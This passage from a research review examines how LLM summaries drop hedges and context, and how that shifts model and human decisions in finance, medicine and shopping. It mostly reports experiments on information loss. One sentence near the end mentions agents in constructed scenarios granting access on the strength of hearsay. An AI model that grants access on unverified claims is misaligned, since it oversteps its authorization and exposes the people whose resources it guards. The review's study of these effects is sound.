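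| Text | Filings: decisions changed (%) | Filings: TVD | Calls: decisions changed (%) | Calls: TVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, read again | 7.0 | 0.050 | 5.7 | 0.041 |
| Summary from a plain prompt | 31.5 | 0.153 | 24.9 | 0.128 |
| Summary from a prompt to keep context | 21.2 | 0.096 | 22.1 | 0.111 |
| Better of two such summaries, chosen by an agent | 19.5 | 0.096 | 19.9 | 0.106 |
| Original with words deleted (LLMLingua) | 49.8 | 0.218 | 59.7 | 0.276 |

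Because the decision models are somewhat random, rereading the same filing changed 7.0% of decisions. Reading a plain summary instead changed 31.5%, so most of the changes were due to compression. But the average shift in probabilities, measured by total variation distance (TVD), was only 0.153, which suggests that many of the changed decisions were close calls. Allowing summaries of up to 40 bullets reduced this shift, but decisions still changed much more often than with rereading.

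When Lee and colleagues had four models summarize the same documents, decisions based on any two models' summaries differed about a quarter of the time. Some models' summaries tended to make decisions more bullish and others more bearish. An investor who always uses the same summarizer could therefore make consistently more bullish or bearish decisions without noticing.

### Missing context

Lee and colleagues examined what the summaries had lost by breaking each document into single facts and sorting them into three groups. Headline facts, such as a rise in revenue, carry the main signal for investors. Context facts, such as caveats, comparisons and offsetting evidence, affect how to interpret a headline. The rest is boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% in the plain summaries. The calls were shorter, and their summaries kept most of the context.

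Lee and colleagues then added missing facts back to the summaries that had changed a decision. For summaries of filings, adding context restored the original decision in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% for the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts. For summaries of calls, the figures were 33% with context and 19% to 27% with the other facts.

Missing context therefore seems to explain some of the changed decisions, but most of those decisions stayed changed after the context was restored. The test is also partly circular, because the prompt for sorting the facts suggested labelling a fact as context if removing it would change how the decision model interpreted a headline. The facts labelled as context were therefore already likely to influence the decision. Context also covers much more than hedges (a comparison with last year's revenue counts, for example), so these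 results don't show how many decisions changed because a summary dropped a hedge such as "may".

### Two remedies

The plain prompt made it hard to keep caveats. It required exactly one fact per bullet and told the model not to combine facts, so the model could include a caveat only in place of a headline figure. A more ordinary request for a summary might lose fewer caveats.

In the first remedy, contextualization, Lee and colleagues change the prompt but keep the limit of 20 bullets. They tell the model to keep the comparison or caveat that gives each figure its meaning, and to preserve the direction and confidence of the original. They also tell it that someone will make an investment decision from the bullets. With this prompt, the share of decisions on filings that changed fell from 31.5% to 21.2%. The improvement on calls was smaller and could be due to chance. Someone who summarizes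 a document without knowing what decision it will inform could not use all of these instructions.

The second remedy, Agentic Context Compression, starts with two contextualized summaries from different models. An agent searches the original for the points where the summaries differ, then selects the one that overstates less. The agent is not allowed to edit the summaries because editing tended to remove context in early trials.

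In one example, Lockheed Martin executives said on a call that they could not yet put a figure on the opportunity from Golden Dome, a missile defence project, and warned that older programs might still cause problems. One summary listed Golden Dome as a main source of new growth and left out the warning. The agent chose the other summary, which kept both qualifications. The decision model's output was neutral after it read the full transcript or the chosen summary, but bullish after it read the rejected one.

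The agent's choices reduced the rate of changed decisions to 19.5% on filings and 19.9% on calls. These rates are not significantly lower than those from the contextualization prompt alone, so most of the benefit seems to come from the prompt, which is simpler to use. Even with the agent, summaries changed decisions about three times as often as rereading did.

### Whether the original decision was right

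The flip rate is measured against decisions made from the full document. Lee and colleagues did not show that those decisions were right, so some of the changed decisions may have been better. The study also used models as decision-makers, and human analysts might notice a missing caveat or already know it from elsewhere.

Models can also change their advice when the same facts are worded differently. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), models advised on high-stakes choices described in terms of either gains or losses. The change in wording moved their recommendations into a different category in 32% of cases, usually a more cautious one when the description emphasized losses. A summary might therefore change a model's decision by rephrasing a fact, even if it leaves nothing out.

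In one case study, Lee and colleagues fed original documents and summaries into a commercial forecasting product and measured the correlation between the ranking of its forecasts and the ranking of actual stock returns. The correlation was 8.3% higher with the agent's summaries than with the original documents, and 23.8% higher than with plain summaries, so it was about 12.5% lower with plain summaries than with the original documents.

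This is useful evidence that compression can affect forecasts of real events, but its strength is hard to judge because Lee and colleagues report only relative changes, without the correlations themselves or a margin of error, and the test covered only three quarters. If the agent's summaries did improve on the originals, the flip rate may also be misleading, because a summary that led to a better decision than the original would count as a failure.

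### How wording changes people's confidence

People respond strongly to how confident a model sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) measured how often people would rely on answers introduced with different phrases.

| Introduction to the answer | People who would rely on it (%) |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4 |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52 |
| "I would answer it's" | 68 |
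| "I'm sure it's" | 88 |
| "I am certain it's" | 96 |

People relied more on the neutral phrase "I would answer it's" than on "I'm pretty sure it's". A sentence with no marker of certainty may therefore sound fairly confident, in which case deleting a hedge would substantially change how certain a claim sounds. All the percentages are multiples of four, so there may have been as few as 25 people per phrase, and small differences between phrases mean little.

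Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether such wording helps people judge whether answers are correct. They showed 301 people answers from older models, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' usual explanations, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. People rated a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time.

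Adding "I am not sure" to an explanation lowered people's confidence. Making the explanation longer raised their confidence but did not help them recognize correct answers. A summary that drops a hedge might therefore raise confidence less because it is also short, although these explanations were not summaries.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people made better-calibrated estimates and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they did no better when they had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. Most knew little about the subjects, so they may have been unable to find a better answer even when they doubted the model's. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time.

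### Hedges and medical questions

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues (2024, *I'm Not Sure, But…*) had 404 Americans answer eight yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they wanted. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, which were right for only half the questions. One group saw every answer without a hedge. In two other groups, half of the answers began with either a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or an impersonal one ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…"). The answers were otherwise identical, so this is a close test of how hedges affect people.

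| Group | Agreed with the AI (%) | Correct overall (%) | Correct when the AI was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9 | 63.9 | 33.0 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6 | 67.9 | 40.1 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8 | 72.8 | 47.8 |
| No AI answers | 58.4 | 74.2 | 64.7 |

First-person hedges significantly improved accuracy, by about 9 percentage points. The smaller overall improvement from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. People who saw no AI answers did best, mainly because the AI was wrong half the time.

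The experiment supports the view that removing hedges can lead people to accept more wrong answers. However, the hedges expressed the system's doubt, not that of a source's author. The impersonal hedges, which are closer to those in scientific writing, had weaker effects. Kim and colleagues also put each hedge at the start of the answer, where it was much easier to notice than a "may" in the middle of a sentence.

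### How often readers open citations

Readers could recover a lost hedge by opening the source, but they seldom do. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% when there was no Overview. They also ended their browsing session more often after visiting a page with an Overview (26%) than after visiting one without (16%).

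The 1% figure is probably slightly low, because the researchers counted clicks on only the first three sources in each Overview. Many searches are also about trivial matters that nobody needs to check. The study cannot show that Overviews caused people to click less, but the difference remained after controlling for the person and several features of the search.

People check sources more often when they have a reason to, but still not often. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students used ChatGPT's references most, but even its click rate was only about 12%. Most of their satisfaction ratings were above 4 out of 5. In the medical experiment, people opened a link for 31% to 35% of the questions but said they had relied on their own reading of the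 linked sources for 64% to 72%. Some may have read only the titles. One participant assumed that an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

A citation may make a reader less careful. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, cites earlier evidence that citations can increase trust even when they give weak support. Showing uncertainty can also discourage checking. In a large experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches when the system showed its uncertainty about relations within an answer, and they said they relied more on the AI and its uncertainty information. When the system instead marked uncertainty on single words or parts of words, people agreed with it more often but were no better at finding errors. So a summary that preserves every hedge could still mislead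 readers who assume the hedges mean someone has already checked the claims.

### The cost of unnecessary hedges

Hedges can also make people reject correct information. Belem and colleagues note that lowering the certainty of a claim may obscure a well-supported conclusion. In the medical experiment, within the group that saw impersonal hedges, a hedge lowered people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right, but raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong.

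If these effects held for any AI system, the benefit of adding such hedges at random would depend on how often the system was right:

change in accuracy = 15.2 × share wrong − 11.7 × share right

The gains and losses cancel out when the AI is right about 57% of the time. For a system that is right 90% of the time, random hedging would lower people's accuracy by 9 percentage points. For first-person hedges, the calculated loss is only 2 or 3 points.

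These figures are rough, because people would probably respond differently to a system they knew was reliable. When the AI was right, the groups that saw some hedges also did no worse overall than the group that saw none. But the calculation shows why hedges should go on the weaker findings. Adding "may" to a summary of strong evidence would make some readers doubt a finding they should accept, and would do little to protect them from weak findings elsewhere.

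Unnecessary hedges also take up time. When an answer had an impersonal hedge, people spent about 23 seconds longer on the question (2.23 minutes instead of 1.84). With a first-person hedge, they reported doing their own web search for 34% of questions instead of 23%. Extra checking is worthwhile if the claim is doubtful, but a clinician who rechecks dozens of firm findings each day will have less time for the uncertain ones. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, so a developer may have a commercial reason to remove them even if they help users.

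### From summaries to purchases

Some research does test how people respond to real model summaries. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that summaries changed the sentiment of their source in 26% of cases, for example from negative to positive. They then had 70 people read either original product reviews or models' summaries of them. People said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary, compared with 52% after reading the original review, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*

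The university and the paper's abstract both report a 32% increase in the likelihood of buying, but the increase is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms. The researchers chose examples with extreme changes in sentiment, so a typical summary would have a far smaller effect. The experiment shows that a badly distorted summary can change what people say they would do, but it did not involve real purchases. A change from negative to positive sentiment is also much larger than the loss of one hedge.

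Zhai and Ching (2026) studied Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews in *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*. Fake reviews tend to resemble one another, so their shared themes can dominate a summary. Sellers who manipulated their reviews received more positive summaries than other sellers with similar ratings. After Amazon introduced the summaries, these sellers' sales ranks improved significantly more than their competitors'.

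This is the closest any of these studies comes to linking a distorted summary to a real outcome for people. But sellers who buy fake reviews may also have changed their advertising or prices, so the comparison does not prove that the summaries caused the extra sales. It also has little bearing on lost hedges, because the distortion came from giving fake reviews too much weight.

### Professionals and real outcomes

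No one appears to have published an experiment comparing the decisions of clinicians, financial analysts or policy staff who read a source with the decisions of those who read a model's summary that left out the source's hedges. A clinician might plausibly treat COPD too early because of a paraphrased X-ray report, but nobody has tested this. The benchmark of clinical notes scored only the text of the summaries, and the agents that granted access based on hearsay were models in constructed scenarios.

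No study seems to have measured how dropping a hedge from a summary affects patients' health, investors' losses or the results of policies. Records of ordinary chatbot use cannot fill this gap, because they show what people typed next but rarely what they believed or did. Experts might be harder to mislead than the public because of what they already know, such as how rarely an X-ray alone establishes some diagnoses, but they might be easier to mislead if they are busy and the summaries are usually right.

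Researchers could study how summaries affect doctors' decisions without putting patients at risk by using old cases with known outcomes. They could randomly give doctors the original report, a model's summary of it, or the same summary with its hedges restored, and ask which test or treatment they would order. Comparing the two summaries would isolate the effect of the hedges. Later records would show which patients had the disease, so researchers could estimate how many needless treatments and missed diagnoses each version would cause.
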